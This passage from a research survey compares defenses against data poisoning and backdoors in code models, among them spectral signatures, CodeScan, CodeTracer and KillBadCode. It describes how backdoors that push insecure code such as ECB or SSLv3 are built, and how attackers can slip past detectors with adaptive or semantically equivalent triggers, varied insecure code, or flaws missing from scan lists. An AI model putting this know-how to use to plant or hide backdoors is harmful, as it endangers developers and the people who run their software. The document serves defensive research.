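The class for `with` is little better than the whole corpus. The class for `jinja2` is more promising than the image class in Tran and colleagues' experiments, and a defender who looked there might find the poison. In the class for `Template`, most uses are poisoned, so the lemma doesn't apply, and the rule that the smaller cluster is suspicious would flag the clean code. If clustering separated the two groups perfectly, the defender would delete the 40 clean uses and retrain on the 160 poisoned ones.

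An attacker can outnumber the legitimate uses of a rare token with a few dozen poisoned files. Outnumbering the clean images in a CIFAR-10 class would take more than 5,000 poisoned images. The defender can't tell from the clusters alone whether a class resembles `jinja2` or `Template`, because an 80/20 split looks the same whichever side is poisoned.

Honest and poisoned uses also share all of these classes. Programmers have legitimate reasons to write `with`, `jinja2` and `Template`, just as they do to write `ECB`. Sharing a class doesn't defeat a defense by itself, since a mislabeled stop sign still resembled the other stop signs. But an honest context for `Template` and a poisoned one may both be ordinary Flask functions. Training also tends to make their representations more similar. Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models on simple children's stories and found that, in larger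 and longer-trained models, the representations of contexts with the same next token became less spread out. Less spread among clean samples would help the defender, but training also pushes the model to represent a poisoned context like an honest one if the same token follows both. Experiments are needed to show how far apart the two groups stay in practice.

### Nothing for the label to contradict

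Exclusionary reclassification, the most reliable test for classifiers, doesn't depend on cluster size. The equivalent test for code would be to remove some files, retrain and check whether the new model predicts the tokens in the removed files.

The untampered model that Schuster and colleagues tested on basicRAT gave CBC a much higher probability than the other modes, so such a check would flag an attacker's file that used ECB. But it would rank an honest programmer's file that used CTR, a respectable mode, as slightly more suspicious. The model gave ECB a probability of 3.8% and CTR 2.6%, so the loss, −ln p, is 3.3 for ECB and 3.6 for CTR.

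Ordinary text has the same problem. More than half of the stories in Wu and Papyan's training data begin "Once upon a time", and only about three quarters of those continue with a comma. Always predicting the comma is the best a model can do, but that prediction is wrong for about a quarter of these stories, even though none of them are mislabeled. Wu and Papyan point out that a model has essentially no chance of reaching zero error when identical contexts have different next tokens. *MiLe Loss* (2023), a paper on training language models, compares next-token prediction to multi-label classification, in which several labels can be correct at once. Each image in the traffic sign data, by contrast, has only one correct label.

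Retraining can make the false alarms worse. If the defender removes all the stories that omit the comma, the new model is trained only on stories that include it and gives the comma an even higher probability. It will then predict the original token for almost none of the removed stories, so the ratio l/p falls close to zero, which the test treats as a sign of poisoning. Removing an unusual design of speed-limit sign does less harm, because the network can generalize from the other speed-limit signs that remain. In code, the test would flag almost any consistent minority habit as poisoned, including secure ones.

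Checks that compare a sample with its neighbors have the same problem. They rely on similar inputs having the same label, but contexts that are identical up to the comma already have different ones. They can also miss real poison, since the same vulnerability may appear in many forms. Yan and colleagues note that poisoned completions can share the same insecure structure while differing in variable names and filenames. They also describe the insecure completion in the Flask attack as syntactically valid and appropriate to its context, so its only flaw is that it is insecure. A rule that bans direct calls to `jinja2.Template().render()` can catch such code, but it doesn't compare a sample with its label.

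Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, agree that the large output space hinders the direct use of classifier defenses, but they argue that it also makes backdoored outputs easier to distinguish. Normal text has points where several next tokens are plausible. A model trained to repeat one fixed sentence assigns a high probability to every token in it, even at such points. Their detector flags an output when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. In most of their tests on chat and question answering, it caught nearly every triggered output with few false alarms.

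This success depends on a long, fixed output, which attacks on completion models need not produce. An attack may insert only the name of an encryption mode, which is a few tokens long. Benign code can also be highly predictable for long stretches. For example, Yan and colleagues note that after the token `month`, models tend to write the same list of month names whatever the prompt. Confidence can therefore reveal some backdoors in generated text, but it is weaker evidence in code than in chat.

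### When a code model does have classes

An experiment on code classifiers suggests that the missing class can't be the whole explanation. In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) tried to find backdoors from a model's weights alone, following a method that Fields and colleagues had published in 2021 for image classifiers. The last layer of a classifier has a separate set of weights for each class. When Fields and colleagues plotted the distribution of weights for each class, the target class's curve was visibly shifted to the right of the others. They called this shift a trojan signature ("trojan" is another word for backdoor).

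Hussain and colleagues looked for the same shift in models built on nine pretrained code models, including CodeBERT and several sizes of CodeT5. The models performed two binary classification tasks. In defect detection, a model classifies code as safe or vulnerable, and the attacker wants it to label vulnerable code safe. In clone detection, a model classifies whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and the attacker wants it to label them as clones when they don't. The triggers were lines of code with no effect or, in defect detection, renamed variables. Poisoning 2% to 5% of the training data gave attack success rates between 97% and 100% in clone detection and between 43% and 99% in defect detection.

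These models had a target label, and the attacker had flipped labels to reach it, yet the two curves showed no shift in any of them. Hussain and colleagues then froze the pretrained weights and trained only the last layer, which should have forced the backdoor into the weights they were plotting. There was still no major shift, even though the attack succeeded between 61% and 74% of the time with renamed variables as the trigger. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a review of the field, describes a second study by Hussain and others that found no significant differences between the attention weights and biases of clean and poisoned CodeBERT models.

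Hussain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Code models are larger than the image models Fields and colleagues studied, so a backdoor can spread over more weights. The triggers are also subtler than an image filter, and learning them may require only small changes. Model size can't easily explain the experiment with frozen weights, where the backdoor could only be in the last layer. But that experiment is weak evidence, because its poisoned models judged only 55% to 57% of ordinary code correctly, not much better than guessing, so they had learned little of the task. And with two classes, there is only one clean curve to compare with the poisoned one.

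Someone who holds that the failure is built in can accept all this, because the claim is that a missing class is enough to break the label-based methods, and other things may break them too. The trojan signature is also a different kind of evidence, since it summarizes the weights of a class without running the model, whereas spectral signatures and activation clustering are based on how the model represents each sample. A trigger could leave the weights looking normal and still produce unusual activations when it appears in the input. According to Hussain and colleagues, the small differences in the weights are magnified only when the model processes a triggered input.

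If subtle triggers and large models can defeat a defense even on a classifier, as this reply holds, then a failed test on a completion model doesn't show that the missing label caused the failure.

The distinction between weights and samples also weakens the view that the failure is built in, because filters that examine samples have sometimes worked on generated text. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested spectral signatures on models that write short descriptions of code. In one attack, which poisoned 5% of the data and used randomly generated dead code as the trigger, the attack success rate was still 100% after filtering with the usual settings, but fell to 4.29% with better ones. The descriptions are free text rather than fixed classes, so in this case the usual settings were a larger obstacle than the lack of a class.

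## The view that poisoned code leaves a trace without a class

The opposing view is that a target class is convenient for a defense but not necessary. A model with a backdoor has learned to react to the trigger, so its representation of a poisoned file should contain that reaction whatever the model writes next. A defender who picks the right representation could then search the whole corpus at once. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) tested this in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*. They observed that earlier tests of spectral signatures had assumed a known target, which a defender can't do when the output may be a sequence of words.

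Their models read the body of a method (a named function in a program) and predict its name, one word at a time. The name can be any sequence of words and word fragments from a vocabulary of 5,000, so there is no short list of classes to search. They left code completion to future work.

### Triggers and targets

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi define a backdoor as a pair of operations. The trigger operation t changes an input x slightly, and the target operation r specifies how the correct output y should change. The attack succeeds when the model F outputs r(y) on the input t(x). This lets an experimenter vary the trigger and the target separately.

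Their triggers are dead code, which leaves the program's behavior unchanged. A fixed trigger is the same snippet in every poisoned sample, such as an `if` statement whose condition is never true. A grammatical trigger is generated at random from a small grammar that varies the keyword (`if` or `while`), the mathematical function, the always-false comparison and the message, so two poisoned samples may have few tokens in common.

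A static target is one output for every triggered input, here the name "create entry". It closely resembles a target label because all the poisoned samples share an output. A dynamic target modifies the correct output. In these experiments the attacker wanted "new" in front of the correct name, so that "sort list" would become "new sort list". Most of the resemblance to a target label is then lost, because the poisoned samples no longer all share an output.

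### Searching the whole corpus at once

The adapted filter does not loop over labels. The defender computes one mean and one matrix M for the whole training set, then makes a single pass to remove the 1.5εn samples with the highest outlier scores. In the CIFAR-10 test with 250 poisoned images, this would remove 375 images instead of 3,750, raising the best possible precision from under 7% to 67%.

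The defender must also decide which activations to use. The naming models have an encoder, which turns the method body into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the name. Before each word, an attention mechanism computes a context vector, which is a weighted average of the encoder's vectors with more weight on the parts of the code that matter for that word. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tried the encoder's output, which is one vector per method, and the context vectors, which number one per predicted word. When they used context vectors, a method's score was the highest score among its vectors.

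Finally, they replaced the top singular vector with the top k, usually ten. The outlier score becomes

s(x) = √( Σⱼ ((R(x) − R̄) · vⱼ)² ), with j running from 1 to k.

For k = 1, this ranks the samples exactly as before. They made the change because inserted code alters a program in complicated ways that may show up in several directions. Earlier tests on images, by contrast, had used a single pixel or a tiny shape.

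Using more directions also answers part of the covariance argument. In the earlier example, where the two means were 20 standard deviations apart, the top singular vector missed the poison because clean files varied more in another direction. The second singular vector can then align with the gap between the means. If the variance in that other direction is 3, the squared score with k = 2 is about 4 for a typical clean file and about 400 for a poisoned one. This works as long as fewer than k ordinary directions have more variance than the direction of the gap.

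### What the filter found

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi trained seq2seq models, which read a method as a sequence of tokens, and code2seq models, which read paths through its syntax tree. The training sets contained about 490,000 Java methods and 408,000 Python methods. The table gives recall at a poisoning rate of 5%, first with encoder output and then with context vectors. Removing the same number of methods at random would give a recall of 7.5%.

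| Target and trigger | seq2seq, Java | seq2seq, Python | code2seq, Java | code2seq, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, fixed | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 17.6% / 96.9% | 4.5% / 97.3% |
| Static, grammatical | 99.9% / 100% | 100% / 99.9% | 6.0% / 96.0% | 4.5% / 97.2% |
| Dynamic, fixed | 48.2% / 99.8% | 99.9% / 92.4% | 12.9% / 96.7% | 4.2% / 97.3% |
| Dynamic, grammatical | 98.6% / 6.7% | 99.8% / 97.4% | 4.1% / 93.0% | 5.4% / 96.9% |

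In all sixteen cases, the better of the two representations exposed at least 93% of the poisoned methods. When the filter catches every poisoned method, it also removes about 2.6% of the clean ones. Retraining on the remaining data usually eliminated the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. But in one Python experiment with 10% dynamic poison, the retrained model's F1 score, which measures how well the predicted names match the real ones, was 23.4, compared with 26.7 for a model trained only on clean data.

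The worse representation often did no better than chance. The code2seq encoder output is a plain average over many paths, which probably dilutes the effect of the few that pass through the trigger. In one Java experiment the ranking reversed, and the context vectors missed nearly everything that the encoder output found.

The dynamic targets matter because a static target gives every poisoned sample the same name, which the filter might be using as a class. Some representations did depend on that shared name. For seq2seq on Java, filtering on the decoder's internal states caught practically all the poisoned samples with a static target, but only 24% to 53% with a dynamic one, even at a poisoning rate of 10%. Under the same conditions, filtering on the encoder output still caught 97% to 99%. The encoder receives the method body but not the name, so whatever distinguishes a poisoned sample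 there must be in the input.

The backdoors with dynamic targets were also weak. In the Python seq2seq models, a triggered input produced the attacker's name less than 20% of the time, yet the filter found almost all the poisoned methods. Evidently a backdoor doesn't have to work well to leave a trace. This helps defenders, but it also suggests that the filter responds to odd-looking inserted code as much as to anything the attacker achieved with it. Some learning is still necessary, since averages of the models' token embeddings (the vectors for single tokens before any further processing) gave a recall below 4%.

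These experiments remove the class but don't test the other argument for built-in failure, that poison becomes rare when the data isn't sorted into classes. A poisoning rate of 5% across the whole corpus is about what Tran and colleagues' filter faced within a single class of images. At 1%, the results were uneven. With static targets on Python, seq2seq encoder output still exposed at least 99.8% of the poison. On Java, neither seq2seq representation found more than 3.9% of the grammatical triggers, and the attack still succeeded about 98% of the time. In Aghakhani and colleagues' attack on a completion model, the share of poisoned files was only a fifth of that 1% rate.

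### Changing only the trigger

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran what amounts to a controlled experiment on where the trace comes from. They poisoned 5% of 300,000 Python functions to attack models that write a one-sentence summary of a function. Every poisoned function had the same false summary, and only the trigger varied. It was either a fixed snippet, a grammatical one, or an adaptive trigger, which renames the variables differently in each function.

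They ran the filter without labels and removed as many functions as the attacker had poisoned. Averaged over one, two and three singular vectors, recall was 94.7% for the fixed trigger, 95.0% for the grammatical trigger and 1.4% for the adaptive one. If the shared summary had produced the trace, the filter should have found all three triggers. On method naming, recall for the adaptive trigger was higher, at 29.8%, but still much lower than for the other two.

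So the explanation looks right, and an attacker can use it to avoid detection. The trace is strong when poisoned samples contain similar added code. Triggers that rewrite common code in a rarer but equivalent style are also harder to detect, by about 25 percentage points on average, according to *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025). An attack whose trigger is an ordinary coding context, such as a call that selects an encryption mode, adds no unusual marker.

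Activation clustering did not work as well without a class. When Yang and colleagues clustered all the functions together at a poisoning rate of 5%, the smaller cluster contained between 42% and 48% of the data, and at most about 12% of that cluster was poisoned. One would expect this if the algorithm had split the functions by some ordinary difference between them.

### Free-form answers outside code

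Recent work on question answering shows that searching for poison without a class can succeed in much larger models. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) agree that defenses built on a classifier's output probabilities don't carry over to generation. But instead of representations, they use each sample's gradient in the output layer, which is the change the sample would make to that layer's weights in training. They split the samples into two clusters by gradient and discard the smaller one. With 10% of the data poisoned, this caught 87% to 100% of the poisoned samples for Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and discarded almost no clean ones. A rival method that clusters hidden activations caught all the poisoned samples, but only 14% to 54% of the samples it flagged were poisoned.

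*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does without the clusters as well. It scores each sample by how evenly its gradient spreads over different directions. The score is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16, where pⱼ is the jth of the gradient matrix's sixteen largest singular values divided by the sum of all sixteen. It is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all sixteen values are equal. A cutoff on this score caught every poisoned sample in all sixteen combinations of data set and attack, and average recall stayed at 100% at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%.

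In both studies the poisoned answer was the normal answer followed by a fixed sentence that invites the user to click a link. This is a dynamic target by Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's definition, so the results are good evidence that a defender needs no class, but weaker evidence that the trace comes from the trigger. The gradient in the output layer depends on the difference between the tokens the model predicts and the tokens in the answer, and both methods compute it before the model has trained on the poisoned data. They may therefore be detecting a sentence to which the model assigns a low probability. It would assign a much higher probability to a call to an ordinary library function, even an insecure one.

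### How much the settings matter

Even if the trace exists, a test might miss it because it was set up badly. Le and colleagues checked this systematically for models that summarize Python functions. They tried 28 settings, combining seven values of k from 1 to 50, representations from two code models (CodeBERT and CodeT5), and removal of either 10% or 15% of the data. They ran each setting against nine attacks, which combined the fixed, grammatical and adaptive triggers with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, for a total of 252 combinations. All the attacks used static targets. Retraining a model for each combination took 1,260 hours on A100 graphics cards.

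The table shows how often the attack still succeeded after filtering, first with the usual k = 10 and then with the best setting found.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% → 0% | 98.25% → 28.07% | 100% → 42.11% |
| Grammatical | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4.29% | 100% → 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 38.95% → 13.68% |

Le and colleagues report that the usual settings were not the best for six of the nine attacks (66.67%). By their figures, however, other settings lowered the attack success rate in only five, and in one of those by a single point. The improvements in the other four are still large enough to undermine any conclusion drawn from the usual settings alone. The filter also screened the test inputs, and a triggered input that it blocked counted as a failed attack, so a defender who only cleans the training data might do worse.

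The results also conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who found that the adaptive trigger survived filtering and the other two did not. Le and colleagues found the opposite at 5% poisoning with their usual settings. They removed more data and set k to 10 rather than at most 3, which may explain some of the difference. So neither study establishes which trigger is hardest to detect in general.

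The best k fell as the poisoning rate rose. At 1%, settings with k of 15 or more mostly stopped the attack, while those with k below 10 mostly left its success rate at 100%. At 5%, the filter worked only with a small k. At 10%, k = 2 gave the best average result, but more than 70% of attacks still succeeded. This pattern follows from the covariance argument, because common poison should appear among the first few singular vectors and rare poison further down the list. Once the filter includes the poison's direction, more directions only add ordinary variation to the scores.

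However, the success at 1% meant discarding many clean functions. When 1% of the data is poisoned and 10% is removed, at least nine in ten of the removed functions are clean.

### Recall and the poison that remains

Researchers usually compare settings by recall, because measuring how often the attack still succeeds requires retraining. Le and colleagues found that recall is a poor guide to how well the defense works. The rank correlation between the two (1 means they put the settings in the same order) was 0.31 overall and close to zero at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

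One reason is that recall ignores how much poison there was to begin with. In a set of 100,000 functions, a recall of 95% leaves 50 poisoned functions at a rate of 1%, and 500 at a rate of 10%. Le and colleagues therefore propose the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of the remaining samples that are clean. If the filter removes a share q of the data,

NPV = 1 − ε(1 − recall)/(1 − q).

With q = 15%, the two examples give 99.94% and 99.41%. The rank correlation of NPV with the success of the defense was 0.76.

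But the formula shows that NPV can't help a defender choose k. For a given data set and removal share, ε and q are constants, so NPV and recall rank the settings of k identically. The higher correlation must come from comparisons between poisoning rates and between removal shares. A cleaner data set also doesn't always mean a safer model. At 5% poisoning, the filtered data was cleanest for the fixed trigger, at 99.83%, yet that attack still worked 28% of the time. The adaptive trigger's filtered data was 99.67% clean, and that attack never worked.

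### Choosing settings without knowing the attack

A defender can't compute recall or NPV without knowing which samples are poisoned, or measure the remaining attack success without inputs that contain the trigger. All three measures are for researchers who planted the poison themselves.

A defender might estimate the poisoning rate and choose k accordingly. Le and colleagues suggest comparing a model's score on test data from the same suspect source with its published score. If many of the test samples are poisoned, a backdoored model reproduces the attacker's sentence exactly, which inflates its score. With the grammatical trigger, the summary score rose from 17.50 to 25.55 at a poisoning rate of 10%, and to 21.51 at 5%. At 1% it reached only 18.00, a difference that could easily have another cause. In that case, Le and colleagues would assume a low rate and use a large k, which seems a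 sensible default for public code, where an attacker's share is likely to be small.

Choosing a representation is harder. CodeBERT worked better against the fixed and grammatical triggers, and CodeT5 worked better against the adaptive one. With the fixed trigger at 10%, the best CodeBERT setting reduced attack success to 42%, but attack success stayed at 100% with CodeT5. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so has no basis for choosing between them. Removing everything that either model flags would avoid the choice, but could discard up to 30% of the training data.

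## The view that defenders should start from something other than a class

All of these filters search for poisoned files without knowing what the attacker wanted. Other researchers start from something the defender already has, such as a list of vulnerabilities to worry about, an insecure suggestion a developer has reported, or code known to be clean. This starting point must then narrow the search and show the defender which samples to distrust, as a target label would.

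### A named vulnerability

CodeScan, the scanner that Yan and colleagues introduced in March 2026, examines a finished completion model by sending it prompts and reading its completions. The defender doesn't need access to the weights, the training data or the trigger, but must name the type of vulnerability to look for and supply clean prompts for it. Yan and colleagues used 20 prompts per vulnerability, each the beginning of a real file, cut off just before a point where an untampered model would write safe code.

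Once the text contains the first token of the insecure completion, a poisoned model tends to add the rest, even with no trigger in the prompt. The defender doesn't know that first token, so CodeScan tries every token in a vocabulary:

1. Append the token to each of the 20 prompts and collect the completions.
2. Parse the completions line by line, replacing variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders so that lines with the same structure match.
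3. Group the completions by structure. If one structure dominates, follow it to the next line.
4. Rebuild a full snippet from the surviving group, using the most common version of each argument.
5. Ask a separate language model (GPT-5 mini in the main tests) whether the snippet contains the named vulnerability. If it does, declare the model poisoned.

In step 3, a group dominates if it has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next largest. With groups of 14, 4 and 2, CodeScan follows the group of 14. If no group dominates, it computes the entropy of the group sizes, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of completions in group i. Entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all K groups are the same size. If H is above 85% of the maximum, the search stops at that line and passes on only the lines the completions shared up to that point. If H is below 85%, the search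 follows the two largest groups. Groups of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 reach 99% of the maximum, so the search would stop.

Yan and colleagues tested 117 models. Of these, 111 had about seven billion parameters and came from three families (CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2); 84 were poisoned and 27 were clean. The other six were larger poisoned models, with up to 34 billion parameters. The attacks targeted three vulnerabilities: the Flask template flaw, web requests that skip the certificate check, and servers that accept connections on every network interface. Half of the attack settings used an added trigger. In the other half, which were triggerless, the poisoned files replaced safe code with vulnerable code and left the prompt unmarked.

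The table gives results for the seven-billion-parameter models. A poisoned model counts as identified only if the scanner flagged it and recovered the attacker's insecure code. BAIT, an earlier scanner built for general language models, looks for text the model repeats almost word for word across prompts.

| Method | Poisoned models identified | Clean models flagged | Average scan of a poisoned model |
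|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 81 of 84 | 2 of 27 | 58 minutes |
| Vulnerability check alone | 77 of 84 | 3 of 27 | 176 minutes |
| BAIT plus vulnerability check | 18 of 84 | 0 of 27 | 319 minutes |
| BAIT | 8 of 84 | 19 of 27 | 272 minutes |

CodeScan flagged the other three poisoned models, but for the wrong code. BAIT did badly because exact repetition is a poor sign of poisoning in code. Even when given the correct first token, BAIT recovered the insecure code from only 36 of the 84 models.

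The version in the second row skips the structural comparison and asks the judging model about every batch of completions, and it did nearly as well as CodeScan. It received the attacker's real first token if six hours ran out, so the true gap may be larger. Still, detection seems to depend mostly on naming the vulnerability, and the structural comparison seems mainly to save time.

Two false alarms in 27 scans is a rate of 7.4%, and each scan checks for only one vulnerability. If errors were independent, a defender who checked a clean model for ten vulnerabilities would have about a 54% chance of at least one false alarm.

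Clean models often wrote code that accepts connections on every network interface, because tutorials do the same. To reduce false positives, the researchers told the judging model to ignore the most common form of this code. Other vulnerabilities may need similar exceptions, and an attacker who knew about an exception could exploit it.

Attackers who know about the scanner could also try to poison less of the training data. In a test on CodeLlama, CodeScan recovered the insecure code even at poisoning rates too low for the attack to work reliably. Varying the insecure code was more effective. When the researchers trained one model on three insecure completions for the same vulnerability, CodeScan found two, so it would still have flagged the model. It missed the third, which rarely appeared even when the trigger was present.

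### A completion that has already gone wrong

CodeScan can detect that a model is poisoned, but it can't identify which files to remove. CodeTracer, which Gao, Quan and colleagues presented in *Beware What You Autocomplete* (July 2026), addresses that problem. It is designed for a company that has trained a completion model and then receives a report of a harmful suggestion. The company needs the reported prompt and completion and all the files it used for fine-tuning, but it doesn't need to know the trigger or how many files the attacker planted.

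First, a language model turns the report into what Gao and colleagues call a fingerprint, a structured description containing the type of flaw, the code in a standard form, ways of disguising it and the offending snippet.

CodeTracer then splits each training file d into functions d₁ to dₙ and uses a pretrained code model to compute an embedding f, a vector that represents a piece of code. Each file's score is the similarity between the quoted snippet c and the closest function in the file:

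H(c, d) = maxᵢ cos(f(c), f(dᵢ)).

Taking the maximum prevents a long harmless file from diluting one short insecure function. CodeTracer keeps the 500 highest-scoring files. A language model then compares each file with the fingerprint and flags those that show the same unsafe behavior.

The similarity search narrows the code to a smaller set with a higher share of poisoned examples, as sorting by label did for images. Most of the tests mixed 20 poisoned files with 80,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 0.025%. If nearly all 20 are among the 500 files that remain after the search, the rate rises to about 4%, close to the rate within the target class in Tran and colleagues' smaller attack.

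Gao and colleagues tried eight attacks on each of the three vulnerabilities that Yan and colleagues had used. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean ones. The researchers report these false positive rates as 0.00, but in the seven attacks with 20 poisoned files, precision was only about 22% to 44%, so most of the flagged files were clean. That matters little when fewer than 100 files are flagged, because a person can read them all and deleting them removes almost no training data. Removing the flagged files lowered the attack success rate from 17–89% to at most 3%.

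The method also worked with eight million clean files and the same number of poisoned ones, where it missed at most 2%. Tracing one reported completion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

Each of CodeTracer's three stages helped it find poisoned files. In tests on the Flask flaw, it missed 31% to 51% of them without the fingerprint, 40% to 95% when it searched by text similarity instead of code embeddings, and 40% to 85% when k-means clustering of the similarity scores replaced the final comparison.

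The ten rival tracing methods missed between 17% and 100% of the poisoned files, but this comparison is less informative because several were built for other jobs, such as tracing a chatbot's wrong answer to a document it had looked up. K-means clustering of the completion model's representations is a more relevant comparison, and it missed between 67% and 91% in the Flask tests.

Gao and colleagues also tested CodeTracer against an attacker who had full knowledge of it. Padding the insecure functions with unrelated code raised the share of missed files to only 5%, and adding comments meant to mislead the judging model raised it to 2% in the same Flask tests. CodeTracer doesn't look for the trigger, so it should also work on triggerless poisoning, although all of its main tests used triggers.

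CodeTracer's main weakness is that it needs a report, and a developer could accept the insecure Flask completion without noticing the problem. Someone could also report harmless code to get another programmer's files removed, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review reports.

The final comparison also matches files that show the same unsafe behavior, whether or not an attacker planted them. If the report concerns ECB, an honest programmer's ECB file can match. Removing that file may make the model safer, but the match is not evidence of an attack.

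A defender might be able to combine the two methods by giving CodeTracer the insecure code that CodeScan recovers. The search could then begin before any developer reported a problem, but only for vulnerabilities on CodeScan's list.

### A small amount of clean code

Programmers repeat themselves, so even a crude statistical model can predict ordinary code fairly well. Researchers call this regularity the naturalness of code. In *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a trigger inserted by an attacker should make code less natural. Their method, KillBadCode, searches for the tokens responsible.

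The defender first trains a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on about 2,000 clean snippets. For a suspect snippet with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the model's cross-entropy is

e = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | tᵢ₋₃, tᵢ₋₂, tᵢ₋₁),

which is low for predictable code. KillBadCode deletes one token at a time and recomputes e. Whenever a deletion lowers e, it adds the decrease to that token's score. After doing this for the whole collection, it takes the ten tokens with the highest totals and removes every sample that contains any of them.

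The totals matter because a single snippet can be misleading. In one example, deleting the ordinary token `hex` helped more than deleting the trigger, `rb`, but `rb` had the higher total across all the snippets. It also matters that the model is crude. On one poisoned data set, the 4-gram model and CodeLlama, a far larger model, both caught every poisoned sample, but the 4-gram model flagged only 3.8% of the clean samples while CodeLlama flagged 92.9%. Sun and colleagues suggest that larger models use more of the surrounding code to make predictions, so an inserted token disturbs them less.

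They tested five ways of poisoning data on each of four tasks: finding defects, finding duplicate code, searching for code and repairing it. Recall was 100% in all 20 combinations. They report an average false positive rate of 8.3%, although the 20 rates they list average about 7%. The highest was 23%.

They also list average precision of about 90% or more, which would require roughly equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples. But they poisoned 1% of the training data, so with a false positive rate of 8.3%, only about 11% of the flagged samples would be poisoned.

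KillBadCode did far better than the methods that rely on representations. On defect detection, spectral signatures had an average recall of 26% and activation clustering 27%. That task has a target label, so their low recall is more evidence that a missing class isn't the only reason the older defenses fail on code.

But none of the four tasks is code completion, and the method may not transfer to it. The method works only if the trigger is unusual, and it examines only the code, so it can't find a trigger in a comment, where Gao and colleagues put theirs by default.

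Sun and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because common tokens make weak triggers. When they used `get` as the trigger, which appears in 61% of the Python samples, the attack on code search worked poorly because that token already appeared with many different outputs. The ECB attack on GPT-2 is a counterexample for code completion, because it succeeded with an ordinary line of code as its trigger.

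Fine-pruning also starts from clean code, but it repairs the model instead of filtering the data. The defender assumes that a backdoor relies on units that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, so they remove these units and then train the model further on clean data to restore its accuracy. Schuster and colleagues tried this in 2021, removing the 80% of last-layer units with the smallest activations. The table shows the results for models attacked with untargeted data poisoning.

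| Model and insecure choice | Top suggestion, before → after | Top-five accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 100.0% → 0.0% | 92.6% → 90.5% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 90.5% → 0.1% | 92.6% → 90.3% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 39.5% → 7.3% | 88.6% → 81.6% |

Fine-pruning almost eliminated the insecure first suggestions on GPT-2, but ECB was still among the top five suggestions in 93.6% of the test files. In the targeted attack on Pythia, SSLv3 remained the first suggestion in a third of the victim's files. The defense also reduced Pythia's accuracy by seven percentage points, more than the poisoning had, but the loss on such a small model doesn't reliably predict the loss on a current one.

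### The change each sample would make

In the gradient-based filters for question answering, each sample's gradient takes the label's place. Wu and colleagues call theirs GraCeFul. For the output layer, the gradient of a sample's total loss is the matrix

G = Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ)hₜᵀ,

where hₜ is the representation at position t, pₜ is the vector of predicted probabilities for the next token, and yₜ is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for every other.

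For Llama-2-7B, G has about 131 million entries. GraCeFul applies a discrete cosine transform to G, which JPEG compression uses to separate broad patterns from fine detail. It keeps the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the result, about two million numbers, and reduces these to 32 before clustering the samples. Wu and colleagues expected poisoned and clean samples to form separate clusters because the model learns one simple rule from all the poisoned samples but many different answers from the clean ones.

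On one data set, filtering by gradients from the output layer or the last attention layer reduced the attack success rate to zero, but filtering by gradients from the first attention layer left it between 60% and 99%.

GraCeFul is also relatively fast. On one data set it took 40 minutes, while a rival that clusters hidden activations took 114. It computes new gradients, so it doesn't need any stored from training. Gao and colleagues rule out gradient-based tracing for completion models because companies don't usually store them. GraCeFul does require the defender to have the model's weights and a lot of memory, and to assume that poisoned samples are in the minority.

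It is unclear whether this would work for code completion. In the tests, the fixed sentence at the end of each poisoned answer made several terms in the sum point the same way. In a file of 500 tokens where only the encryption mode is unusual, only one of the 500 terms would reflect the attack. A defender could compute the gradient only for the tokens that choose an encryption mode, but would again have to guess what the attacker chose.

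### An attacker who doesn't want a vulnerability

An attacker's target in a classifier must be one of its labels, so a defender who searches every label, as Neural Cleanse does, is sure to include the target. With CodeScan, the defender supplies the list of vulnerabilities to search for and may leave out the one the attacker chose. The defender therefore has to assume part of what a search over labels would have found.

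Yan and colleagues reply that security auditors already look for a limited number of serious, well-understood flaws, and that known attacks on completion models mostly aim at such flaws because they work reliably. This is a reasonable defense of CodeScan as an auditing tool, since any sensible list would include ECB and SSLv3. But attackers can read the same lists and choose flaws that aren't on them. The evidence also covers few vulnerabilities. The main tests of CodeScan and CodeTracer used the same three, and Yan and colleagues tried two more in a smaller test.

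An attacker might also want a model to suggest code that isn't vulnerable. For example, a software company could plant files that make completion models recommend its own paid library. The suggested code would be secure and work. CodeScan's structural comparison might find the repeated call to the library, but the judging model would reject it because it contains no vulnerability. The defender couldn't just drop that check, because models also repeat a lot of harmless code. BAIT, which has no such check, flagged 19 of the 27 clean models.

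None of these papers reports a test of a favored library, so the last column of this table is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | What the defender needs | Would it catch a favored library? |
|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | A list of vulnerabilities, clean prompts and access to the model's completions | No, unless the defender adds that library to the list and changes the final question |
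| CodeTracer | A reported completion and the fine-tuning files | Only if someone reports the recommendation as suspicious |
| KillBadCode | About 2,000 clean snippets and the suspect data | Only if the trigger or the library's name is unusual enough |
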